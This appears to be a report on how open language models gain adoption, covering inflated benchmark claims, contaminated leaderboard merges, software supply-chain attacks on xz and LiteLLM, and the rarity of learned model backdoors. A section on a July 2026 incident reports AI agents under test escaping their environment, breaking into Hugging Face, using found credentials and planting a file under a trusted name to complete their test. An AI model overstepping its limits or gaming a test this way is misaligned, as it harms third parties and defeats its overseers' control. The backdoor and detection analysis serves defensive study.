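The best evidence that performance does attract users comes from the choice between base models. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and found that Chinese ones overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, the Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and the American ones had 723 million. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for most of the Chinese total. Qwen's share of new fine-tunes and adapters rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while the share of Meta's Llama fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. Uploaders advertise some of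 these Qwen derivatives as trained on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude.

Lambert and Brand argue that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because people choosing an open model tend to take the best one. The order of events partly supports this argument. In December 2024, the strongest Chinese open model passed the strongest American one on Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models. The lead in downloads followed about eight months later.

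But most people downloaded smaller models than the ones that won on Arena. DeepSeek V3, which took the lead for China, has 671 billion parameters and needs a cluster of expensive processors. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as all the models from six other companies combined, including OpenAI and Nvidia. Qwen's share of new derivatives also began to climb with Qwen2.5 in September 2024, three months before the lead changed on Arena. Small Qwen models may well have been the best of their size, but the Arena comparison doesn't test that.

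Hardware costs help explain the preference for small models. Open weights are free to download, but larger models need more hardware to run. Many developers evidently accept a weaker model that they can afford to run. Alibaba's Qwen3 family includes 66 models in a wide range of sizes, so a developer with almost any budget can find one that fits.

Licences may also matter. Lambert and Brand credit Llama 3's success partly to its permissive licence and range of sizes. Hugging Face reports that Western organisations increasingly want alternatives to Chinese models that they can use commercially, so for some adopters the country of origin outweighs a lead in performance. None of these sources separates the effects of price, licence and performance.

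American releases have sometimes done very well despite the Chinese lead. To compare models of similar size, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth most-downloaded model in its size class at the same age:

relative adoption = downloads after t days / tenth-place downloads after t days

After a week, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored 19 on this measure and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 17. After six months, GPT-OSS scored 20. Both models came from famous companies, which fits the idea that well-known names attract users. But they also had weak competition. The second most downloaded model in GPT-OSS's size class was an older Mistral model, with a sixth as many total downloads. A strong model in a size class with so little competition could succeed even if its developer were unknown.

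Records from OpenRouter, a service through which developers send queries to many models, come closer to measuring actual use. Among the leading open models there, the Chinese share of text processed rose from under 3% to over 70% in 14 months. A model from Xiaomi, a company better known for its phones, reached 27% of the total within about a month of its release. OpenRouter's users can switch models very easily and pay for what they use, so these shifts may show how quickly they respond to performance, price or both. Longpre and colleagues chose not to rely on OpenRouter because of its limited range of models and users.

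### Reputation, visible claims and real gains

These results are consistent if performance affects adoption mainly when people hear about it. Most developers who work with open models hear about a new Qwen or DeepSeek model and its scores, and many of them switch to it. A fine-tune that improves on Qwen by five points gets no such publicity. Its uploader often publishes no scores, and few people download it. A well-known model's name attracts users even to repackaged copies from other accounts.

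It is less clear how much a claimed performance gain increases adoption without a well-known publisher. The studies of documentation suggest that an informative card helps, but Nvidia's maths model had a good card and a famous publisher and still had few users. The download records also can't show whether users believed a claim, tested it or never read it.

A correlation between performance and downloads also does not show what causes adoption. Hugging Face could test this by randomly showing visitors a model card with or without the model's scores and comparing download rates. Researchers could also compare a model's downloads before and after an independent leaderboard first lists it, since the model itself would not have changed. The studies described here used neither method.

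The records suggest that an attacker needs more than a better adapter to get noticed. The adapter in the database example might be five points better than the official model and still go unnoticed among thousands of others. The uploader would do better to attach it to a popular base model and announce the gain where developers will see it, and neither step requires the gain to be real.

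## Models that spread on claimed gains

A model can spread to many developers before anyone has checked its claimed gains. The best-known example is Reflection 70B, a language model released in September 2024 that failed an independent test within two days. More recently, a group of Qwen models that uploaders advertise as trained on Claude's reasoning has been downloaded hundreds of thousands of times.

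### Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, chief executive of HyperWrite, a small New York startup, announced that he had fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B into "the world's top open-source model". His published scores included 99.2% on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. Shumer credited synthetic training data from another startup, Glaive, and a method called reflection tuning, which trains a model to look for mistakes in its own answer before giving it. According to VentureBeat's *Meet the new, most powerful open source AI model in the world* (2024), his team had checked for contamination with a program that searches training data for test questions.

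Shumer said that the announcement had overwhelmed his demonstration site with traffic and that his team was looking for more processors. Commercial hosting companies also adopted the model, and one of them, DeepInfra, repeated the assurance about contamination on its page, *Reflection Llama 3.1 70B*. Even OpenAI's head of applied research believed the claims until he tested the model, according to Air Street Press' *Reflections on Reflection*. These accounts show strong interest, but not how many people built the model into a product.

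VentureBeat's *New open source AI leader Reflection 70B's performance questioned, accused of fraud* (2024) gives the sequence that followed:

- On 7 September Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, found that the downloadable model matched the older Llama 3 70B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. It scored well below Llama 3.1 70B, its supposed base. Shumer blamed a faulty upload.
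- On 8 September Artificial Analysis reported on a private version that Shumer's side had let it query. This version did better, though not as well as claimed, and the testers could not tell what model they were querying.
- On 10 September Shumer apologised. Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, said that he had not been able to reproduce the scores he had given Shumer.

Shumer's team then uploaded new weights, but these performed significantly worse than the private version, according to The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024). Users also found signs that the private service was sometimes sending their questions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Chaudhary denied this. In *Report* (gileneo, 2024), a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, one participant posted another tester's results for eight subjects. Reflection scored about the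 same as Llama 3.1 70B in seven and 3% higher in mathematics.

In early October, Chaudhary published an explanation, the training data and new scores. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) lists the new scores alongside the old ones.

| Benchmark | Announced (%) | Revised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.9 | 90.9 |
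| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 91.0 | 89.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 79.7 | 70.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.2 | 95.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.1 | 87.6 |

Chaudhary blamed the inflated mathematics scores on a bug in the test program, which mishandled responses from an outside service. If he was right, the contamination check could not have caught the error, because it examined the training data, not the scoring. He also admitted that the team should not have launched without testing. Critics were not satisfied, and one pointed out that a month was long enough to train a new model that fitted the story. The revised scores came from one of the model's makers, while outside testers had found little or no improvement over Llama. Shumer conceded that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported".

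The episode put people off the model. A volunteer who converts models to other formats refused leafspark's request to convert the re-released version because the explanation read like "more lies on top of lies". By June 2026, a Hugging Face listing showed the original with 97 downloads in a month. It still had about 1,710 likes, which stay on a model's page after people stop using it.

### Contaminated merges on the Open LLM Leaderboard

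Reflection found an audience because a founder with a following announced it. An unknown uploader could get attention through the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face ran the same tests on thousands of submitted models and ranked the results. In *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, Hugging Face reported that the leaderboard had more than two million visitors over ten months.

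In late 2023, models with 7 billion parameters were outranking models ten times their size. Users looked into the reasons in a discussion on the leaderboard's site, *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*. Both of the datasets in the title contained questions from TruthfulQA, one of the leaderboard's tests. Some of the high-ranking models had been nowhere near either dataset themselves but descended from models trained on one. One line of descent was:

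Nectar → LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO → trinity-v1 → go-bruins-v2.1.1 → GreenNodeLM-v3olet-7B

A Hugging Face employee tested the models that users had listed, confirmed contamination on at least TruthfulQA, and said the site would flag them. Users tracing model ancestry by hand had also wrongly listed SOLAR, a model from the Korean company Upstage, before someone pointed out that Upstage had used a cleaned copy of the data.

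According to one participant, the contamination spread because merging software had become so easy to use. People combined the highest scorers to get a slightly higher score, and others then combined the results, until some entries contained eight or more models. The uploader of one merged model asked to withdraw it after learning that Hugging Face had flagged one of the models in it. Here, scores led people to adopt models they had not vetted. But these people were competing on the same leaderboard, and a company choosing a model for its product has more than the score to consider. Hugging Face later observed that many of the 7,500 models it had tested were little used.

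Some of the contaminated models were good. One person in the discussion preferred go-bruins to larger models for fantasy games. Another thought it was better than any other 7-billion-parameter model they had tried, and praised its dialogue and grasp of humour. A third, who had tried it on harder questions, guessed that its average score should have been about 66 instead of 75, which would still be strong for its size.

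### Qwen models trained on reasoning attributed to Claude

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, producing text called a reasoning trace. An uploader can fine-tune a smaller model on traces from a stronger one, which is a form of distillation. In spring 2026, an uploader called Jackrong fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B this way and named the result after its supposed teacher, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

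Jackrong's model card for *Qwen3.5-27B-Claude-4.6-Opus-Reasoning-Distilled* showed 163,328 downloads in the previous month. A Hugging Face listing from late May showed 178,000 downloads and 2,860 likes. By mid-June, another listing showed 87,400 downloads and 2,880 likes. A compressed version for home computers had another 167,000 downloads. Repeated and automated requests may account for many of these downloads, but a like requires a deliberate click, and the model had over a thousand more likes than Reflection.

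The datasets were small. An early copy of the model card, dotkaio's *qwen3.5-27b-Claude-4.6*, lists three, whose names give sizes of 3,000, 250 and 700 examples. The 3,000 are described as Claude Opus 4.6 traces, the set of 250 is named after the older Opus 4.5, and the 700 appear to come from Qwen itself. In the later card, Jackrong leaves the set of 250 out of the list of "all datasets used" but still thanks the group that made it. A few thousand examples can teach a model a new format or a tidier style of reasoning, but they are much less likely to give it the knowledge or ability of a far larger model.

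Jackrong claimed that the fine-tune was much more stable and autonomous than Qwen's original, and that in coding tools it could work for more than nine minutes without help, while the original often stalled. These claims rested on trials by two users, one of whom ran the model on a single consumer graphics card. Part of the improvement may have come from a repaired chat template, the file that arranges a conversation in the form the model expects, rather than from Claude. Qwen's official template crashed on a type of message that coding agents often send. Jackrong's version fixed this, but anyone could make the same repair to the original model without training it.

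Some developers had a practical reason to switch. In a post on NVIDIA's forum, *Success with QuantTrio/Qwen3.5-27B-Claude-4.6-Opus-Reasoning-Distilled-v2-AWQ*, one complained that Qwen3.5 models thought too long and often looped endlessly on trivial questions. Jackrong's models seemed to solve this. The developer had spent a month trying Qwen models, so the choice rested on experience rather than blind trust in a score. But it was still a judgement about how the model behaved, and the file was a third party's compressed copy of Jackrong's second version.

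### What later tests found

Jackrong's later cards include direct comparisons with the base model. The table collects the accuracy results, all of which come from the uploader's side.

| Fine-tune | Test | Fine-tune's score | Base model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Distilled-v2 | Programming, 164 problems | 92.7% | 94.5% |
| Qwopus3.5-27B-v3 | Programming, 164 problems | 95.7% | 94.5% |
| Qwopus3.6-27B-v2 | MMLU-Pro, 350 questions | 87.4% | 84.9% |
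| Qwopus3.8-27B-Flash | MMLU-Pro, 2,500 questions | 91.3% | 92.7% |

The second version of the Claude-distilled model scored below the model it was meant to improve. *Claude‑Opus‑4.6 Distilled Qwen3.5 v2*, a blog post by Old Zhang's AI Learning, also reports a 7.2% drop on MMLU-Pro, a harder test of general knowledge, and 24% shorter reasoning.

The third version solved two more problems than its base out of 164. If it solved those two and everything the base solved, two equally good models would still produce a result this favorable to the third version a quarter of the time, given that they differed on two problems. The lead of nine questions in 350 is also weak evidence, because it is about one standard error if the two scores are treated as independent. The score fell on by far the largest test, which had 2,500 questions. In *Qwopus3.8-27B-Flash*, Jackrong openly reports this loss as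 a tradeoff for faster and less wasteful reasoning.

The card for the third version, Jackrong's *Qwopus3.5-27B-v3*, also includes third-party results from Benjamin Marie, who writes about language models. Jackrong says they show that the model matches or beats Qwen on most tasks while using far fewer words. Marie's report is titled "Trading Accuracy for Efficiency", which suggests a less flattering reading of the same results.

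According to the same card, Jackrong examined the traces used to train the second version and concluded that some might be "fabricated", meaning that the claimed teacher had never written them. The word "Claude" in a model's name is therefore an unverified claim. It may also have been the main attraction for thousands of people, though no one has measured that.

Later versions depend even less directly on Claude's reasoning. Companies such as Anthropic usually show users a summary of a model's reasoning, not the full text. To work around this for *Qwopus3.6-27B-v2*, Jackrong's team took complete traces from open models, had a large Qwen model summarize them, and trained a small Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to turn the summaries back into full traces. They then gave the small model Claude's summaries and answers, and trained the final model on its output, about 14,000 reconstructions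 of how Claude might have reasoned.

Not all the outside testers were independent. Kyle Hessling, who compared an early Qwopus3.6 model with its base on 16 prompts, discloses in a web version of the test, *Qwopus3.6-27B v1-preview*, that he was working with Jackrong to get computing power for a full training run. He reports in *Evaluating Qwopus3.6-27B v1-preview* (Hessling, 2026) that the fine-tuned model produced text 12.7% faster, but he had compressed it more heavily than the base, and a smaller file generally runs faster on the same hardware.

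### Copies and imitations

Anyone can copy a model card along with the model. The dotkaio copy repeats the claims and the two users' trials word for word, although nobody reports having tested that upload, which had three downloads in a month. TearDropAi put Jackrong's card under the name of Alibaba's original, *Qwen3.5-27B*, where someone looking for the base model might find it. Another user, leobobo, who uploaded *qwen_3.5_27B_v1*, further fine-tuned the second version, which had scored below its base.

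Imitators made similar claims about their own models, often with less testing. Gogeta70, in *Qwen 3.6 27B Opus*, describes "a significant improvement" and says in the same sentence that no benchmarks have been run. rico03, in *Qwen3.6-27B-Claude-Opus-Reasoning-Distilled-GGUF*, reports training on about 14,000 Claude traces and promises that the model keeps all of Qwen's ability in coding and mathematics. The six benchmark scores in the card's table are Alibaba's official figures for the base model, and rico03 gives none for the fine-tune. The table's heading makes the source clear, but a hurried reader could still mistake the scores for the fine-tune's results.

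hesamation's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-Claude-4.6-Opus-Reasoning-Distilled* has the largest claimed gain, scoring 75.7% on MMLU-Pro against 42.9% for its base model. The test had only 70 questions, and hesamation warns readers to treat it as a rough check. The gap of 23 questions is too large to be luck, but the base model's score is probably too low. Jackrong's team measured 84.9% for a smaller Qwen3.6 model on questions from the same benchmark. The test program accepted only answers in a set format, and the base model may have reached many correct answers but failed to present them in that format. Training that fixed the format would then look like a large gain in knowledge.

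### A more careful test of distillation

A Hugging Face article from June 2026, *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency*, shows how uncertain the benefits of such training are. Its author fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on records of stronger models completing coding tasks, then tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The models tested are not Jackrong's, so the scores are not direct evidence about Jackrong's models.

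A harness is the program that gives a model its tools and passes the results back. The author used two harnesses, Pi and OpenHands, for the main comparisons and trained two successive versions for each.

| Harness | Base model | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi | 42.70% | 28.09% | 40.45% |
| OpenHands | 24.72% | 34.83% | 23.60% |

In Pi, the first version was trained on about 1,600 records of closed models at work, without their reasoning, and solved 13 fewer tasks than the base model. The author noticed failed tool calls and loops, and suspects some records were badly exported. The second version was trained on about 1,200 records from open models, with full reasoning, and came within two tasks of the base. It broke problems down better but tended to keep exploring until time ran out. It also had only one hour per task, while the base had three.

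Training helped in one case, the first OpenHands version, which solved nine more tasks than its base. Each figure comes from a single run, and with 89 tasks, a score near 40% has a standard error of about five percentage points. The two-task gap is therefore too small to be meaningful, and the larger gaps could also shrink in a second run. Still, good teachers and a dataset of successful examples did not guarantee a better model.

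The official score for the same base model on the same benchmark is 59.3%, measured with a different harness and uncompressed weights. That is nearly 17 points above the best result here, a larger difference than any that training made. rico03's card includes 59.3% among its six scores, but the files it describes are compressed, so a developer who downloads one should not expect to get that score.

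### How to measure contamination

The most direct way to check a suspicious score is to test the model on new questions. Scale AI, a data company, wrote GSM1k, a new mathematics test in the style of GSM8K. A model that had memorised GSM8K rather than learned school mathematics should score lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Air Street Press reports that Gemini, GPT and Claude models showed little sign of memorisation, but that Phi and Mistral models did poorly.

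The new questions may simply be harder, so testers need a second model for comparison. For a fine-tune, the base model is a natural choice:

inflation = (fine-tune − base on old questions) − (fine-tune − base on new questions)

The database adapter scored 76% on the public benchmark, and the official model scored 71%. If the company wrote new questions of the same kind and the adapter got 68% and the official model 69%, the adapter's gain would drop from 5 points to −1, so the estimated inflation would be 6 points. If the official model had also seen the old questions, the inflation from that would cancel out, and the estimate would cover only the inflation the adapter added.

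The inflation estimate is imprecise when the tests are small. With 500 questions in each set and scores near 70%, its standard error is about 4 points, or somewhat less because both models answer the same questions, so an estimate of 6 points would suggest inflation but not prove it. An honest developer could also get a positive result by training on material that happens to resemble the old test more than the new one.

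If a benchmark keeps adding questions, testers can compare a model's scores on questions published before its training with its scores on those published after. For a derivative, the relevant date is its last fine-tune, not the base model's training. Comparing results before and after the whole test is changed is cruder. Hugging Face replaced its leaderboard's benchmarks in 2024, partly because of contamination in GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and some models moved by as many as 59 places, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*. Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201* describes overfitting or contamination as the most likely reason. But the new tests were also harder and covered different skills, and Hugging Face had changed how it averaged the scores.

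Other methods look for traces of the test itself. The tool that leaderboard users tried compares how predictable the test text is to a model with how predictable it is to a reference model. It gave trinity-v1 a score of 0.95 for GSM8K, and one user had proposed manually checking any model that scored above 0.9. Users of the tool need to know a suitable reference model, usually an ancestor, but model cards often omit this information. Investigators who have the training code can read it, as the PostTrainBench judge did.

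Deliberate cheating is harder to catch. Jim Fan, an Nvidia researcher quoted by The Decoder, considers such cheating easy enough for student homework. He says a developer can train the model on rephrased test questions or on newly generated ones that resemble them. A search for exact copies would miss both. He recommends blind comparisons by human judges or private tests held by a third party.

### Doubtful scores without signs of sabotage

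The cards, tests and discussions of these models contain no evidence that any uploader planted harmful behaviour. The accusations against Reflection's makers concerned false scores and a disguised Claude service. Most of the leaderboard contamination looks careless. Jackrong published training code, reported unfavourable results and advised users to run their own tests.

The tests measured only performance and speed, and would not have exposed a backdoor. Jackrong's team states that Qwopus3.6-27B-v2 has not had a complete safety evaluation. Training on another model's output is also risky because the student model can pick up hidden traits from text that looks harmless. These cases show that many people will download a model because of a doubtful score, a few users' trials or a famous name, but they are not examples of anyone using a gain as bait.

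## Compromised packages and model repositories

Attackers have repeatedly put malicious code into files that developers had good reason to trust. The best-documented cases involve ordinary software packages, including a standard tool for AI developers, and a few involve model hubs. People chose these files because they were useful, had a trusted name or looked popular, or a program fetched them automatically.

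### xz Utils

xz Utils is a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. For years it had a single volunteer maintainer. From 2021 an account called Jia Tan sent the project useful patches, while other accounts complained on its mailing list that the maintainer was too slow. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and later took over making releases.

Two releases in early 2024 contained a backdoor, in the older sense of a secret way into a computer. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates them to late February and 9 March. Most of the malicious code was in two compressed files that looked like test data. The step that activated it was only in the release archive, the package Linux distributions use to build their own versions, so someone reading the public repository would not have seen it.

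The code started running through a feature that xz had adopted in 2023 to go faster. Processors support different instructions, so xz had more than one version of its checksum routine, and a small function called a resolver picked the best one when a program started. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, showed that the backdoor replaced two of these resolvers. This let it act before the program had finished loading and take over a function that SSH, the standard tool for remote login, uses to check a user's key. SSH does not use xz directly, but Debian and several other distributions had modified it in a way that loaded xz's library.

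Andres Freund is a developer of the PostgreSQL database, not a security researcher. According to bentsukun (2024), he was running benchmarks when he noticed that SSH logins took more processor time than they should. With the infected library, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, because the backdoor searched long lists of function names in memory. Freund had also seen odd errors from Valgrind, a program that checks how software uses memory. The attacker had tried to remove those errors in the second release and had discussed the changes publicly as ordinary fixes.

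Freund published his findings on 29 March, about five weeks after the first infected release. By then, few distributions had included either version, and most of those only in pre-release systems.

The attacker only had to win over the maintainer, and did so by contributing useful work. Everyone else received the new version because it was the next release of a familiar project, and there is no sign that anyone installed it for its faster checksums. The speed-up also gave the malicious code a legitimate part of the program to hide behind.

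### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program call AI models from many companies through one interface. It often has access to the keys for all those services, which makes it an attractive target. Most developers get it from PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. Attackers published malicious versions there twice in 2026.

The first attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build system ran. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that the build system always downloaded the newest version of Trivy without checking the file. Attackers had published a malicious Trivy release, and LiteLLM believes that they used it to steal the credentials with which they uploaded two infected versions of LiteLLM on 24 March. LiteLLM was therefore compromised in the same way as its users later were, through the automatic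 update of a trusted tool.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked the infected versions. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's account is probably more accurate, because PyPI runs the registry and breaks its figure down into stages.

PyPI used the count to estimate how many installations fetch whatever version is newest. Developers and their programs normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or about 1,700 times a minute, so the share during the attack was roughly:

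119,000 / (1,700 × 152 minutes) ≈ 46%

PyPI estimates the share at 40–50%. The estimate is based on an average installation rate, but the attack took place on a Tuesday during European working hours, when the rate may have been higher and the share therefore lower. Even so, a large fraction of LiteLLM's users received the malicious code without deciding to install that version. They, or someone whose software they used, had chosen LiteLLM earlier.

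FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack to PyPI, is an example. It explains in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that a plugin in Cursor, an AI code editor, depended on LiteLLM and downloaded it automatically. The malware ran every time Python started, and it also started Python itself, a bug that made copies multiply until the machine crashed.

A bug in the malware probably sped up the discovery of the attack. The security company Trend Micro argues in *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* that nobody would have noticed the attack if the malware had been better written. This may be overstated, because PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM, and the first report about telnyx, another package infected after the Trivy breach, came 1 hour and 45 minutes after upload. By August, Ofonagoro (2026) had reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack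 Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the malicious releases might have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a bundle of the program and everything it needs, were not affected. The image pinned its components, meaning it specified an exact version of each, so it did not include the new release.

### LiteLLM in October 2026

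LiteLLM introduced a stricter release process after the March attack, but on 21 October an attacker used that process to publish another malicious version. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to May, when someone mistakenly published a file containing the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The company soon removed the file but never cancelled the key.

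In October the attacker used the key to enter that system and found an access token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub account. The attacker then stole tokens from two engineers. A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a device in the company's office, but LiteLLM had relaxed this rule that week to publish bug fixes more often. This let the attacker start the release as one person and approve it as another. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have allowed the attacker to remove the rule anyway.

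LiteLLM says its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. A user who checked the signature would have confirmed that the file came from LiteLLM, but would not have learned that it was malicious.

Docker users were exposed this time. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the labels "latest" and "main-stable" both pointed to infected images. A publisher can move such a label from one image to another, so a company that requested the stable version could have received one only minutes old.

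The infected package was on PyPI for about an hour and three quarters. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites the security company Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads. At the installation rate PyPI used for March, that would be about 28% of all installations in that time, compared with 46% in the first attack. The share may have fallen because more developers pinned their versions after the first attack. But the two counts come from different organisations, and the normal installation rate may have changed in seven months.

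Within about four and a half hours of the upload, someone was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals do this to run AI services at the victim's expense. When Martin's article appeared on 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore any version published within a recent period, such as the last three days. This would have protected developers from both malicious LiteLLM releases, which were removed from PyPI within hours, but not from xz 5.6.0, which was available for five weeks before Freund reported the backdoor. A cooldown also delays security fixes unless the developer makes an exception for them. It doesn't help people who want the newest version on the day it comes out, as many do with AI models.

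### Names that change hands

An attacker can also take over a trusted name after its owner has stopped looking after it. In 2022 someone took over ctx, a Python package that people already used in their code, by registering an expired domain, according to Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *litellm supply chain attack and securing python dependencies*. The maintainer's email address had used that domain, so the domain's new owner could reset the password for the PyPI account.

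A model hub has a similar weakness if it lets a new user register the name of a deleted account. Programs usually request a model from Hugging Face by account name and model name. If a laboratory deletes its account and a stranger registers the same account name and uploads a model with the same model name, programs that requested the original will fetch the stranger's file without any change to their code. Old tutorials will also send new users to it. Developers can protect themselves by specifying the hash of the version they want, because a replacement would have a different hash.

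Dead references are probably common, given how many base models Chen and colleagues saw disappear from Hugging Face. Their count does not show how often the account name also becomes available, because an owner can delete a model and keep the account.

### The fake Privacy Filter

In May 2026 an attacker imitated a new OpenAI model, Privacy Filter, on Hugging Face under the account name Open-OSS. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attacker copied the model card almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was an instruction to run a script after downloading the files.

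The script, loader.py, first printed fake training output so that it looked like an ordinary model loader. On Windows, it then downloaded a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other credentials. The attack failed on Mac and Linux machines. A safe file format for the weights would not have prevented this, because the user ran the malicious code separately.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". The evidence is strongest for the likes, since 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names following one of two patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. The number of real victims is unknown. Fake popularity may have attracted some of them, since the trending list shows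 repositories to people who were not looking for them. It may also have reassured developers who, like some of those in the 2023 interviews, take popularity as a sign of trustworthiness.

HiddenLayer also found a nearly identical script in six repositories that the account anthfu uploaded on 24 April. One was named DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Another's name combined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with "Claude-4.6-Opus-Reasoning-Distilled", the same name hesamation had given to a fine-tune with a very large claimed gain. A third used "Qwopus", Jackrong's name for a series of Qwen fine-tunes. HiddenLayer does not suggest that hesamation or Jackrong had anything to do with the malware.

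Here the attacker did use the reputation of improved models as bait. A familiar name already implied a better model, so the attacker did not need to improve anything. HiddenLayer gives no download figures for the six repositories, so it is unclear how well this worked.

### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them complete the test. They got in by uploading a malicious dataset, which Hugging Face's servers processed automatically, so the attack didn't depend on a person choosing to use the dataset.

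An intruder in a model hub could change files that thousands of developers download. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on the site), and it verified that its published packages and container images were clean.

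According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access. Agents also modified one of Hugging Face's private source code repositories and proposed a change to it, but nobody merged or released the change. They created new public datasets and used public dataset repositories to store private data they had taken. Because the agents did write to the public part of the site, Hugging Face's finding is best read as meaning that they did not alter what other people had published there for use.

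That finding is also weaker than the one about the company's own packages. If someone replaces a model's weights using the owner's credentials, the change looks like the owner's work. Hugging Face would have to ask the owner or examine the new file to tell the difference, and it did not explain what it had checked in its disclosure, published on 16 July during the investigation. The agents' aim makes the finding more plausible, since altering other people's models would not have helped them with the test. A thief or spy with the same 14 credentials would have had more reason to alter them.

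In the clearest case of substitution in the incident, an agent placed its own file under a trusted name in OpenAI's internal store of software packages, so anyone who requested the trusted file could have received the agent's instead. OpenAI found no evidence that any of its systems fetched or ran the agent's file.

### Comparing the lures

| Case | Why people or programs took the file | Payload | Means of discovery |
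|---|---|---|---|
| xz Utils, 2024 | New release of a familiar project | Secret access through SSH | Slow logins during benchmarking |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Automatic updating of a useful package | Credential theft | A bug in the malware crashed a machine |
| Fake Privacy Filter, May 2026 | OpenAI's name and apparent popularity | Credential theft | HiddenLayer identified the malicious script |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Automatic processing of an uploaded dataset | Access to internal systems | Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring |
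| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Automatic updating from the official source | Credential theft and remote access | LiteLLM learned of it after about 80 minutes |

Usefulness made xz and LiteLLM popular long before the attacks, and by the time the malicious versions came out, many users were no longer deciding afresh whether to adopt each release. Measured performance gains did not lead people to take the malicious file in any of these cases. The same could happen with a model. A developer might test an adapter carefully, adopt it for a real five-point gain, and set the product to load the newest version from then on. An attacker who later took over the uploader's account could then deliver a malicious version without offering any gain.

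### Why no learned backdoor appears among these cases

All these attacks relied on code or stolen access. None involved a model or adapter that really performed better and also had a backdoor trained into its weights, though researchers have built such models in experiments. These few incidents don't prove that nobody has released one, but attackers have clearly had opportunities. There are two plausible reasons why the known attacks used code or stolen access instead.

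One possibility is that learned backdoors are rare because criminals have easier ways to make money. Malware that steals passwords can pay off the same day, as the October attack on LiteLLM showed. A learned backdoor is worth something only if a developer builds the model into a product, and the attacker then has to find that product and get the trigger into its input. The attacker also has to train the model, or at least an adapter for it. Whoever ran the anthfu account had chosen models that people wanted and could have tampered with the weights, but put the malware in a script instead.

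This reasoning applies best to thieves in a hurry. The attacker who backdoored xz spent more than two years working on the project to gain secret access to other people's computers. Someone that patient might well think a backdoor in a widely used coding model is worth the effort.

The other possible reason is that people rarely detect learned backdoors. Freund noticed half a second of extra work and FutureSearch noticed a crashed machine, but a model with a learned backdoor does the same number of calculations as a clean copy and need not contact any server. A user who triggers the backdoor by accident sees one strange answer and will probably assume the model made an ordinary mistake. Even a researcher who investigated would find it hard to prove that the uploader had planted the behaviour deliberately.

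How much the lack of cases says about rarity depends on the chance of detection. Suppose that n models with learned backdoors are in circulation and that people have the same independent chance, d, of exposing each one:

probability that nobody exposes any = (1 − d)ⁿ

If each backdoored model had a 50% chance of being detected, the chance of five all going unnoticed would be only 3%, so a lack of known cases would be good evidence that few exist. If the detection rate were 1%, the chance of a hundred all going unnoticed would be 37%. The true rate is unknown, but it is probably closer to 1%, because few people who download a model examine its weights for backdoors.

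The economics give some reason to think that ordinary criminals rarely use learned backdoors. The lack of a known case is only weak further evidence of this, and even weaker evidence that patient attackers don't use them. Researchers could get better evidence by measuring a detector's success rate on backdoors they had planted themselves, then using it to scan a large sample of popular fine-tunes and adapters.

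## Experiments with adapters and checkpoints that raise scores and carry a backdoor

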